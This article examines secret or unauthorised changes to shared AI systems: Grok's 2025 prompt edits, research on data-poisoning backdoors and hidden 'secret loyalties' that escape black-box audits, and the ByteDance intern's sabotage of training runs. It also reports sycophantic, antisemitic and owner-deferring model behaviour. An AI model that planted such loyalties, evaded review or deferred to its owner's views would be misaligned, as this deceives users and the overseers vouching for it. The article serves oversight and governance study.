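# Secret changes to shared AI systems by individual researchers, and how research labs guard against them

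## What counts as a secret change to a shared AI system, and where can one be made?

Large teams build and maintain the AI models behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and no one on these teams sees all of the work. One group collects text, another writes training code, another decides what counts as a good answer, and another runs the finished model for millions of users. Each group trusts that the others' work is what it appears to be. Someone with access to one part can therefore change how the whole model behaves, and if they keep quiet, their colleagues may describe, test and sell the model for months without knowing it has changed.

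A shared AI system is a model together with the data, code, instructions and settings that several people depend on and no one person owns. Developers train the model in two stages. In pre-training, a program adjusts the model's weights (billions of numbers) until the model predicts a huge body of text well. In post-training, developers shape the model's behavior with smaller, selected datasets and reward signals (scores that mark some answers as better than others). Once the model is deployed, the operator adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes to it) and chooses serving settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

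### Covert and unilateral

A covert change is one that its maker conceals from, or knowingly does not report to, the colleagues entitled to know of it. A unilateral change is one that a person makes on their own judgement, without the agreement that the organisation requires. Changes are often both covert and unilateral, but either can occur without the other. A team leader who switches on a new reward signal without sign-off and announces it to colleagues has acted unilaterally but openly, so they can object and quickly switch it off. If two members of a data team agree to add some material and keep it from the safety reviewers, the change is covert, but neither person acted alone. If the lab has two-person review, a rule that no change takes effect until someone other than its author has approved it, they may even have technically complied.

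The people who can make secret changes are insiders, meaning anyone with legitimate access. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), raises concerns about both junior staff and executives. Junior researchers and engineers handle the data and weights directly and attract less notice than executives do. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as business need and pressure their reviewers. AI models are now insiders too. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code and assess newly trained models. In the worst case, it says, these models might deliberately insert bugs or design flawed experiments.

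### Cases that look similar

A covert change differs from an honest mistake in what its maker knew. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Anthropic's programming tool had become forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced part of the trouble to a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of the reasons for its actions. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, and finding the cause took over a week. By that account, nobody concealed anything. If the person who made the change had noticed the bug and chosen not to report it, the mistake would then have become a covert change.

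An emergency fix can skip review without being secret. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their impulsive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. An engineer might make such a repair alone at night because the reviewer is asleep, but if the engineer reports it in the morning, colleagues can check it and reverse it. Many organisations authorise this kind of repair in advance, in which case it is not unilateral either.

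OpenAI had also not announced the original update to users, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its own staff knew about the update, so it was not covert in the sense used here, whether or not the public should have been told. The same is true of most decisions that management keeps confidential. A company that changes its model through its ordinary procedures without telling outsiders is practising commercial secrecy. A change becomes covert when an executive hides it from safety staff or directors who are entitled to know under the company's own rules, or orders a subordinate to hide it.

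Approved blind tests are harder to distinguish from secret changes, because the people being tested see exactly what the victims of a secret change would see. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models in which researchers planted a hidden allegiance for auditors to find. The auditors' instructions ranged from a general description of such allegiances to the name of the favoured actor. In a proper test of this kind, someone accountable has approved the deception, a record of it exists from the start, and the auditors learn the truth afterwards.

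Leaking is a different offence, since an employee who passes the system prompt to a journalist breaches confidentiality but doesn't change the system. Apollo Research, which treats AI models as a new kind of insider, likewise lists unauthorised disclosure separately from sabotage and theft.

### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security has long distinguished between confidentiality (keeping secret what should be secret), integrity (keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (keeping them running). Stealing a model's weights violates confidentiality, secretly altering the model violates integrity, and an attack that takes down the data centre violates availability.

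Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. This covers both a covert change that a group agreed on and a unilateral change that everyone knew about. They think integrity gets less attention than availability or confidentiality. Outages cost money at once, and the think tank RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but no equivalent exists for tampering.

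Among attacks on integrity, they distinguish sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests tend to reveal it. Subversion gives the model hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. The crudest form is a steady political slant, which testers can find by asking about politics often enough. A backdoor is worse, because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. They rank secret loyalty as the worst form, in which the model works for the attacker across all sorts of situations, on its own initiative and without a trigger. They judged that models could not yet do this but might soon be able to.

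*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, uses the term more widely. It calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. That includes narrow loyalties active only under certain conditions, which people can already train into openly available models. The wider sense is more useful, provided it covers only loyalties that somebody put there on purpose. It then excludes a preference written into a company's published rules, which is an open loyalty that customers and critics can challenge, and a goal that emerges from training without anyone intending it, which is a failure of alignment.

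Well-meant changes fit this scheme badly. Suppose a researcher secretly makes a model more cautious about medical questions because she thinks its answers are dangerous. She is not trying to degrade the model, and it does not serve her. Banerjee and Aarne's two types both assume an attacker, and she would not see herself as one. Their definition of integrity still covers her case, because her colleagues are now vouching for a model whose behaviour they have not agreed to and do not know about.

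### The places where a change can enter

Practice differs between laboratories, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Layer | Who can normally reach it | When a change takes effect | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Product engineers and prompt writers | Minutes to hours | A line of readable text |
| Serving settings | Engineers who run the model for users | Minutes to hours | A configuration entry, with prompt and weights unaltered |
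| Post-training data | Researchers, data contractors, AI models that write examples | After the next training run | The examples, if the lab keeps the dataset |
| Reward signals | Post-training researchers | During the next training run | A scoring rule and its weighting in the training set-up |
| Written behaviour rules | A small group of authors | When developers next train on them | An edited document, sometimes a public one |
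| Weights | Staff who run training and store its results | When the servers load the new file | A file that no longer matches its recorded fingerprint |
| Training code | Research engineers and coding agents | During the next training run | An entry in the code's history |
| Evaluations | Testing and safety teams | At the next release decision | Altered tests or scores, with the model unaltered |

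Prompt changes take effect quickly because they don't alter the weights. OpenAI released its prompt fix on the Sunday night, while restoring the previous model, which began on the Monday, took about 24 hours. A prompt is also plain text, so people can read it and compare versions. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback and to have found, by comparing them, lines that could explain the flattery. But people can read a line without knowing its effect. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction limiting the length of Claude's messages in its programming tool, after weeks of internal testing showed no harm. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after staff had been deleting lines of the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each and a broader set of tests had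 shown a 3% drop in one evaluation.

Changes to serving settings are easier to overlook because the prompt and the model stay the same. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors who rated Claude's answers, because that traffic carried an "internal use" flag. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this lasted eleven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weakened safeguards, so this was possible before.

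Changes to reward signals can spread in ways developers do not foresee. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began using so many metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Developers had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward signal that, unknown to them, scored creature metaphors highly. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also grew in responses written without it. Anthropic also had an accident in how it scored its models. In several training runs, the scoring process had access to the model's private reasoning. Developers want to keep that reasoning free of training pressure so that they can trust it when they check for bad intentions. A report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the affected share of training episodes as 5.1% for Claude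 Mythos Preview and 2.7% for its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that one such error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models.

Written behaviour rules, by contrast, are highly visible. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for its models, and the company trains them on the document. Anyone can compare two published versions, but outsiders cannot see whether the training followed the text.

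Directly tampering with a model's weights is hard to hide, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Developers save copies of the model throughout training and log the error rate of each, so sudden damage stands out. Replacing the whole model with a different one is the more serious danger, but developers can detect it by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version. This check works only after training ends, because the weights change at every training step and there is no fixed copy to compare against.

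Altering an evaluation changes what colleagues believe about a model, and so what they release, without changing the model itself. In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering model update because its test results looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. That was an oversight, but someone who secretly removed such a test would leave colleagues just as reassured.

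### One line at night, or a few hundred examples

Suppose two employees at a research lab are both convinced that people fly too much. One of them, an engineer, adds a line to the system prompt late one night telling the assistant to recommend trains over flights. By morning, users are sharing screenshots of the assistant recommending trains even for trips to Hawaii. A colleague checks the prompt's history, finds the line with the engineer's name and the time of the change, and deletes it. The assistant behaves normally from the next conversation on.

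The other is a researcher who adds three hundred conversations to a post-training dataset of several hundred thousand. Each gives decent travel advice that leans slightly towards taking the train. Some weeks later the lab releases a model trained on the dataset, and users notice at most that it seems to recommend trains often.

Nobody can open that model and find a line containing the bias, because it is spread across the weights and was added along with other changes. OpenAI says its updates often combine many minor adjustments that were tested separately. In April 2025, each candidate change had looked beneficial by itself, and even afterwards the company could offer only an "early assessment" of their combined effect. The small number of examples offers less protection than it seems to. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor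 into models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. That experiment tested triggers planted in pre-training, so it is only suggestive for a mild bias added later. The goblin case is perhaps a better guide. OpenAI first saw that pattern clearly in November 2025 and had not found the cause when training of GPT-5.5 began, even though nobody was hiding anything and users were reporting it.

Undoing the change is harder as well. Deleting the three hundred examples does nothing to a model that has already learned from them. The lab can go back to an older model and lose every other improvement, or it can train again. Anthropic retrained after a bug in one dataset taught a model both to misbehave and to admit it. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but that it restarted training from before that dataset anyway. An easier option is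 to instruct the model to avoid the habit, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5's goblins. But the model's own answers may already have gone into the next model's training data, where OpenAI also found many goblins.

The researcher does leave one piece of evidence, the dataset. It matters because questioning the finished model may reveal little. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that auditors who could study only the models' answers mostly failed to expose the planted loyalties. But the dataset helps only if the lab has kept it and has a reason to look, and even then the examples may look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne think simple backdoors are somewhat easier to detect, because the triggers appear in the training data as plain text, but they also describe a disguised form of tampering that got past an AI reviewer told exactly how the attack worked. The engineer's line is far easier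 to find, but it reaches every user at once and may do harm before any colleague is awake, as happened in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

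## What happened when Grok's instructions were changed without review?

Grok is both a private chatbot, like ChatGPT, and a public account on X, the social network that Musk also owns. Anyone can tag @grok under a post and the bot replies publicly, so a bad line in its system prompt reaches a large audience within minutes. In 2025 that audience was also looking for political bias, because Musk had promoted Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and as an alternative to his rivals' "woke" chatbots. Twice in the first half of that year, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without approval, and both changes involved subjects that mattered to Musk.

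### February 2025: the sources Grok had to ignore

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February, and within days its answers embarrassed the company. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok named Trump, and some screenshots showed it naming Musk as well. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), staff added a line to the prompt that barred Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, and promised a permanent fix once they knew the cause.

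Users found another hasty instruction around 23 February, when they asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and asked to see the instructions behind its answer. Grok had been instructed to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that an employee had thought the change would help and had made it without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee came from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved at any point.

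xAI removed the line, and when Euronews (2025) repeated the question, Grok answered "Elon Musk". The line had not even worked well. In one archived conversation Grok printed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender".

Babuschkin argued that the system was "working as it should" because users could read the prompt and had caught the mistake. He had a point, but colleagues should have caught it before release. The Decoder reported that the change had slipped through review before a larger update went live, which is hard to reconcile with an employee making it without asking anyone. If nobody reviewed the line, xAI had to start enforcing review, but enforcement alone would not fix the problem if a reviewer had seen the line and let it through.

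Babuschkin said the employee made the change unilaterally. It is less clear that the change was covert, since the employee apparently meant well and there is no sign that they hid the line from colleagues. Hiding it from users would have been difficult. Babuschkin said at the time that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that people could see what it asked Grok to do. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin explained as a way to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

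### May 2025: "white genocide"

Early on Wednesday 14 May, the Grok bot on X began bringing up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When one user asked about the streaming service Max going back to the name HBO, and another about a baseball player's pay, the replies turned to claims of a "white genocide" against white farmers. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised such killings (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Musk, who was born in South Africa, had long promoted the idea. It was also in the news that week because the Trump administration had just brought a small group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees.

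Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Gizmodo and CNBC then confirmed it. When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok apologised and returned to the subject. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on farms. By Thursday the replies had apparently stopped, and the existing ones had disappeared from X.

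xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. Newsday (2025) reports the main points. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company said that this violated its internal policies and core values and that it had carried out a thorough investigation. It also admitted that it already had a review process for prompt changes and that this process "was circumvented", in words quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

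xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on "every prompt change". It also promised to add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

In its explanation, xAI did not name the person responsible or say how they had got past the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* observed that the company did not mention any consequence for them either. The person may have been able to edit the live prompt directly or approve their own change, or a colleague may have approved it without proper scrutiny. Each of these faults needs a different fix, and "additional checks" could refer to any of them. Babuschkin had described the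 February change as one person's unchecked decision, so it is odd that a review process had existed at all. Either xAI introduced review after February and failed to enforce it, or it had review all along and two people got around it within three months.

xAI did not publish the offending line. The best-known version of it comes from Grok itself, which told users that it had instructions to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to bring this into unrelated answers. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that a chatbot is not a reliable source about its own prompt, because language models often make things up. In February the same sort of evidence proved accurate, but only because Babuschkin confirmed it.

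### Was it a rogue employee?

Many people doubted xAI's explanation. Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025) pointed out that this was the second known time someone had altered Grok to give a particular response on a topic that concerned Musk, and that xAI had blamed its staff both times. While the bot was misbehaving, Musk shared a documentary on X that promoted the same theory. The article asked whether Grok's truth was that of random employees or of xAI's "extraordinarily powerful founder".

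Golbeck noticed that Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points, although chatbots normally vary their answers, and concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response. Before xAI had explained anything, the investor Paul Graham wrote that it looked like the buggy behaviour you get from "a recently applied patch". Both observations fit xAI's claim that the cause was a change to the prompt, but neither shows who wanted the change.

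Grok's repetition of Musk's opinions is weaker evidence that he ordered the change than it looks. An employee who shared his views or hoped to please him would have produced the same result, and everyone at xAI knew what he thought about South Africa. It is also possible that the change had some kind of approval from above and that xAI disowned it once it went wrong. The hour of the change and its clumsiness are slight evidence against a planned release, though xAI's later planned releases were also clumsy. Babuschkin's denial that Musk was involved applied only to the February incident.

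xAI could have settled much of this. A prompt under ordinary change control has a history that records who altered it and when, and the company was able to give the time of the edit to within a few minutes. It very probably knew whose account made the change. Publishing the edit and the review record, even with the name removed, would have shown whether a lone employee was a plausible explanation. Without them, "an employee did it" is a claim by the party with the most to lose from any other answer. It may still be true.

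### July 2025: the remedies fail a test

xAI published the first of the promised files on GitHub that same Thursday. On 15 May Grok had also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, saying it was sceptical of the "mainstream" figure of six million. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI blamed the unauthorised change for this as well, while The Decoder wrote on 19 May that the company had not clarified the matter. But the published files included an official line describing Grok as "extremely skeptical" and not blindly deferring to "mainstream authority or media". This line could well have contributed, and without the files nobody outside xAI would have known to ask about it. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about the Holocaust.

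Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the prompt again, this time openly. It added instructions to the published file to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Reporters spotted the new lines within days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, covered users' complaints on the morning of 8 July. Later that day, Grok wrote that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism, named Hitler as the best historical figure to deal with the problem, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline for a while and deleted posts.

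xAI's analysis, published on 12 July, blamed three lines in the bot's instructions. The company found them by removing or varying parts of the instructions and watching when the behaviour stopped. One line told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI explained that, in a thread full of hate speech, the bot had prioritised matching the thread over its core values. Most observers had blamed other lines, which they could read, as Simon Willison did at first in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, a page of his weblog.

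xAI said these lines had reached the bot through "a code path upstream" of it, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. An update had introduced "deprecated code", old code that developers have marked for retirement, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said the underlying language model was not involved.

Willison then found that the text about offending people was missing from the entire history of the published prompts. xAI had promised that the public could review every change, but by its own account, the instructions that did the damage had never been public. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison attributes the gap to staff copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and advises making the system publish each prompt automatically whenever it goes live. If xAI's analysis is right, the published files led readers to suspect the wrong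 lines.

Review did not help either, because xAI's new rule covered employees editing the prompt, and in July an update to the surrounding code brought back old text. Reviewers who looked only at the prompt file would have found nothing to object to. xAI did not describe the July lines as unauthorised, and nothing suggests that anyone added them secretly. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. At about 7 p.m. Eastern time, Grok's account announced that it was removing posts. Sixteen hours is a long time for a public account that was praising Hitler, whether the round-the-clock team was slow or did not yet exist.

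The prompt may not have been the whole cause. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that adjusting the system prompt does not turn other companies' models to Nazism. Musk's explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", also suggests a weakness in the model. In June he had publicly asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training Grok, and many of the replies were false. It is unknown whether any of that material reached the model that misbehaved in July. Even if it did, Musk was in charge and had announced the plan, so it would not count as a covert change.

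### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

The next model, Grok 4, came out on 9 July. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its view on a contested subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Willison reproduced this with a question about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and saw search terms that began with "from:elonmusk". In an Associated Press report carried by The Star, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), he said this was "extraordinary" to watch.

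xAI called this a fault and gave a cause. Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said and followed that. Willison (2025), in *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*, reproduces the statement along with the repair, a new line in the published prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The company published this change on GitHub, as it had promised.

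A model that searches for its owner's views before taking a position on Gaza looks, from the outside, much like one with a secret loyalty. The difference is whether anyone intended the behaviour. xAI's explanation is plausible, because a model with web access and limited information about who owns it could start doing this without being told to. If it is correct, reviewing edits to the prompt could not have prevented the problem, since nobody had added a line about Musk. Someone would have had to test Grok 4 on political questions before release and read its searches. Outsiders did that within about a day, because the product displayed the searches.

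### Has xAI kept publishing the prompts?

xAI did publish Grok's system prompts for a while. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found prompts on GitHub for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and the "Grok Explain" feature, along with the text that xAI inserts ahead of developers' own instructions when they use its models. It also noted that xAI had committed to updating the files regularly. Three Chinese developers in the same comparison, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, published nothing about the system prompts of their best models.

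The updates then became rare. In late October 2025, xAI's list of repositories showed that the prompts had last changed on 2 September. At least one more change followed that autumn, because in January 2026 an Ars Technica article, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, reported that the safety rules in the repository had last changed two months earlier. By the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the project, listed the last change as six months old and the maintainers' responsiveness as inactive. The repository was still public in September 2026, and xAI may have added to it since the spring.

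The repository of Grok's published prompts went six months without an entry. xAI had rewritten the prompts several times in one month in 2025, so it probably changed the live versions during the gap without updating the published ones. A reader who consulted the files in May 2026 would have had no way to tell. This makes a neglected repository somewhat worse than none, because it still looks like a disclosure.

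xAI has continued to release instructions in other ways. In July 2026 it published the code of Grok Build, its programming assistant, which contained the assistant's system prompts. But Willison noted that the whole codebase, more than 800,000 lines, arrived as a single entry. That shows what the instructions were on one day, and nothing about who had changed them or when.

The company's formal rules also omit these promises. The risk framework that xAI (2025) issued at the end of December lists system prompts among its safeguards. They enforce Grok's basic policy on refusing harmful requests and instruct it not to deceive users, so anyone who can edit the prompt unchecked can also switch off a safeguard. Yet the framework does not commit xAI to publishing prompts or require a second person to approve edits. Its section on information security addresses theft of the weights and neglects tampering,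 as Banerjee and Aarne say the industry generally does. The framework does let employees report breaches of it anonymously, with protection from retaliation, and it treats public comments on X as a way to find problems, which the public had already done.

### Why people noticed

The Grok cases show how vulnerable a system prompt is when review fails. In May, one edit made in the middle of the night had changed a large share of Grok's public replies by morning. xAI removed the February line as soon as users complained, and apparently ended the May episode within the day by restoring the earlier text.

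Outsiders noticed each of these problems quickly, for reasons that don't apply to most AI systems. Grok's replies on X are public, so strangers could compare them, whereas two people chatting privately with an assistant would each have seen one odd answer. People discovered the February line because Grok printed it on request. They noticed the May change because it was botched. Golbeck thought its writer had made a mistake that caused the reply to appear far more often than intended. If the instruction had worked as she imagined, with Grok promoting the theory only when someone asked about South Africa, users would have argued with the answer, and many would have attributed it to the posts Grok learned from. The change might have lasted for months.

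In April 2025 The Decoder again asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok had previously named Musk and Trump, but now it replied that the question was hard to settle, even when the reporter rephrased it. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company was steering the model by other means, perhaps by further training, and called for openness about those methods too. Babuschkin replied "Good point". Nobody outside xAI knows whether the shift was deliberate, a side effect of another update, or a change one person made secretly.

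The Grok incidents are a poor guide to secret changes in training, because both of the unauthorised changes xAI admitted were to prompts, and we know about them because they were crude and happened in public. A bias added through training data need not be crude or public. Colleagues with access to the data would be best placed to find it, but in February and May 2025 it was not colleagues at xAI who raised the alarm.

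## How have institutions treated researchers who tampered in secret?

xAI investigated its own incidents and named nobody. Elsewhere, outsiders have judged researchers who tampered secretly with shared work. The judges include a Beijing court, a US federal agency, a university ethics board and the programmers who look after Linux. Only one of these cases concerned AI models, and most of its facts are still in dispute.

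### The intern at ByteDance

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu, a Peking University student who had worked there since 2021. The dismissal became public in October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had wrecked the training of ByteDance's main language model. People claimed that the disruption involved more than 8,000 GPUs (the chips used to train models) and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Chen (2024), in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. ByteDance, quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, confirmed that he had "maliciously interfered" with a research project's training, but denied any effect on its commercial products or large models and called the rumoured scale exaggerated.

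In an internal disciplinary notice on 5 November, ByteDance told staff that Tian had written and altered code to disrupt training in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. The company reported him to his university and to two Chinese anti-fraud industry alliances.

A company insider told Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, that ByteDance sued Tian because he did not seem to grasp how serious the affair was. According to the insider, he had repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and reported the alleged defamation to the police. In late November a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the suit, which sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but Mo and Goh of Reuters noted that it was unusual to sue an intern, and for so much. Legal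 experts cited by TechNode (2024) thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power.

The court of first instance found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had claimed. It rejected the company's claim for 8 million yuan, brought as a civil wrong separate from the contract, and its demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网科技). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

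The size of the penalty is unclear. Bloomberg saw a ruling and reported that Tian had to pay the 500,000 yuan and also forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, which sounds like a single penalty. The judgment is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check this or find out why the judges rejected the larger claim.

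### What Tian admits and what his colleagues allege

Tian gave his side on a Chinese podcast on 12 October 2026. He said that a new intern had begun taking other people's computing time and then shutting down their programs. The victims were mostly quiet people, he said, and complaints to the team's leader had changed nothing. So he had ChatGPT write a program that froze or stopped the intern's jobs, which freed the chips for everyone else. He called this a kind of simple justice, though immature and wrong. He had earlier told Bloomberg that it was a "vigilante act".

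Less than thirteen hours later a long public statement appeared, and five former colleagues vouched for it by name. The Chinese business site Huxiu describes it in 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026). Another Chinese outlet set the two accounts beside ByteDance's notice, in 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), and they differ on almost everything:

| | Tian, 2026 | ByteDance, 2024 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
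| How long | About five times in roughly ten days | June and July 2024 | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Why | To stop an intern who was bullying others | Discontent over the team's resources | His own project was short of chips, and a rival project was gaining them |
| What he touched | One intern's jobs | A research project's training runs | Two projects, and software that the whole training cluster shared |
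| How | A program that stopped or froze jobs | Writing and altering code | Altering shared code so that the failures looked accidental |

The colleagues also give the only detailed account of how the team found out. Training of their video-generating model, Goku, began to break down every day or two, and later it would hardly run steadily for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock and met every morning and evening to hand over. Tian came to meetings and was in the group chat where they discussed possible causes. The colleagues allege that he used what he learned to adjust his code.

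On 30 July someone noticed altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The team's leader asked Tian about this, and he said he had wanted to study the code. They did not pursue it further that day. The next day another colleague found a batch of suspicious scripts in Tian's personal folder, and ByteDance's security staff then questioned him.

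If this is right, it qualifies Banerjee and Aarne's expectation that ordinary performance tests will reveal sabotage. The Goku team could see that something was wrong, but for months they did not realise that someone was causing it, because engineers expect large training runs to fail. As 虎嗅网 points out, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, with no saboteur involved. Some of the Goku team began to doubt their own technical judgement. Once they had a suspicious piece of code and a login record to compare it with, they needed about two days to identify a suspect.

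The colleagues were there and made their allegations under their own names. 凤凰网科技 checked three of their public profiles and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku project. But they are also the injured party, they published more than two years after the events, and no court has ruled on their allegations. Their account seems to conflict with ByteDance's assurance in 2024 that only a research project was harmed, since they describe management assigning its new chips to Goku. Either they exaggerated the damage or the company played it down, and both had a reason to.

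Tian's account is weak for a different reason. It is hard to reconcile with what he reportedly said before. A screenshot that circulated in October 2024 has him claiming that someone else altered the code as he was leaving and blamed him for it. On the podcast he said that he had never blamed anyone else, had never denied what he did, and had gone to the police only to learn who was posting about him. He also said that he had apologised to a large internal meeting in late July 2024. He may have confessed inside the company and denied it outside, but in that case his claim that he never denied it is untrue.

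Even in his own version, Tian admits to acting secretly and unilaterally. When the interviewer asked whether stopping the other intern's programs was much the same as what that intern had been doing, Tian replied that it was different, because the other man had administrator rights and did it more openly. Colleagues can at least see open bullying and complain about it.

The former colleagues also make an allegation about Tian's own project, not about disrupting anyone's work. He ran a project to generate images from text, with a thousand or more GPUs. Each day his colleagues tried what they took to be his model on an internal server, and each week he reported progress. They allege that after his dismissal they found the model on the server was PixArt, a freely available one made by others, and that the model he was actually training was far worse than the demonstrations. Neither ByteDance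 nor Tian had responded to this allegation by 13 October 2026.

### A prize and a start-up

In early December 2024, days after the court accepted the suit, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, gave a best paper award to *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, which ByteDance produced with Peking University. Tian was the first of its five authors. The paper introduced a faster way to generate images, working from a coarse sketch to fine detail. The alleged substitution concerns a later, internal extension of that method, not the experiments in the paper.

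Some people objected to honouring him. NeurIPS replied that it judges a paper's scientific merit and does not consider the authors separately. This rule is defensible for a prize, because four other people also wrote the paper and an awards committee has no way to investigate an employment dispute in Beijing. But it meant that the award, which did more than anything else to restore his reputation, took no account of his conduct.

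ByteDance had also referred the matter to Peking University. Bloomberg reported that Tian finished a master's degree there in 2025, while IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* describes him as a current doctoral student. Under either account, the university did not expel him. One AI company offered him a job and then withdrew the offer. But by October 2026, investors led by the Chinese venture firm 5Y Capital had put nearly $30 million into his start-up, which builds models that simulate the physical world, at a valuation of $200 million. Tian has conceded that the scandal and the award brought him an unusual amount of attention.

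### Ethanol in the cell cultures

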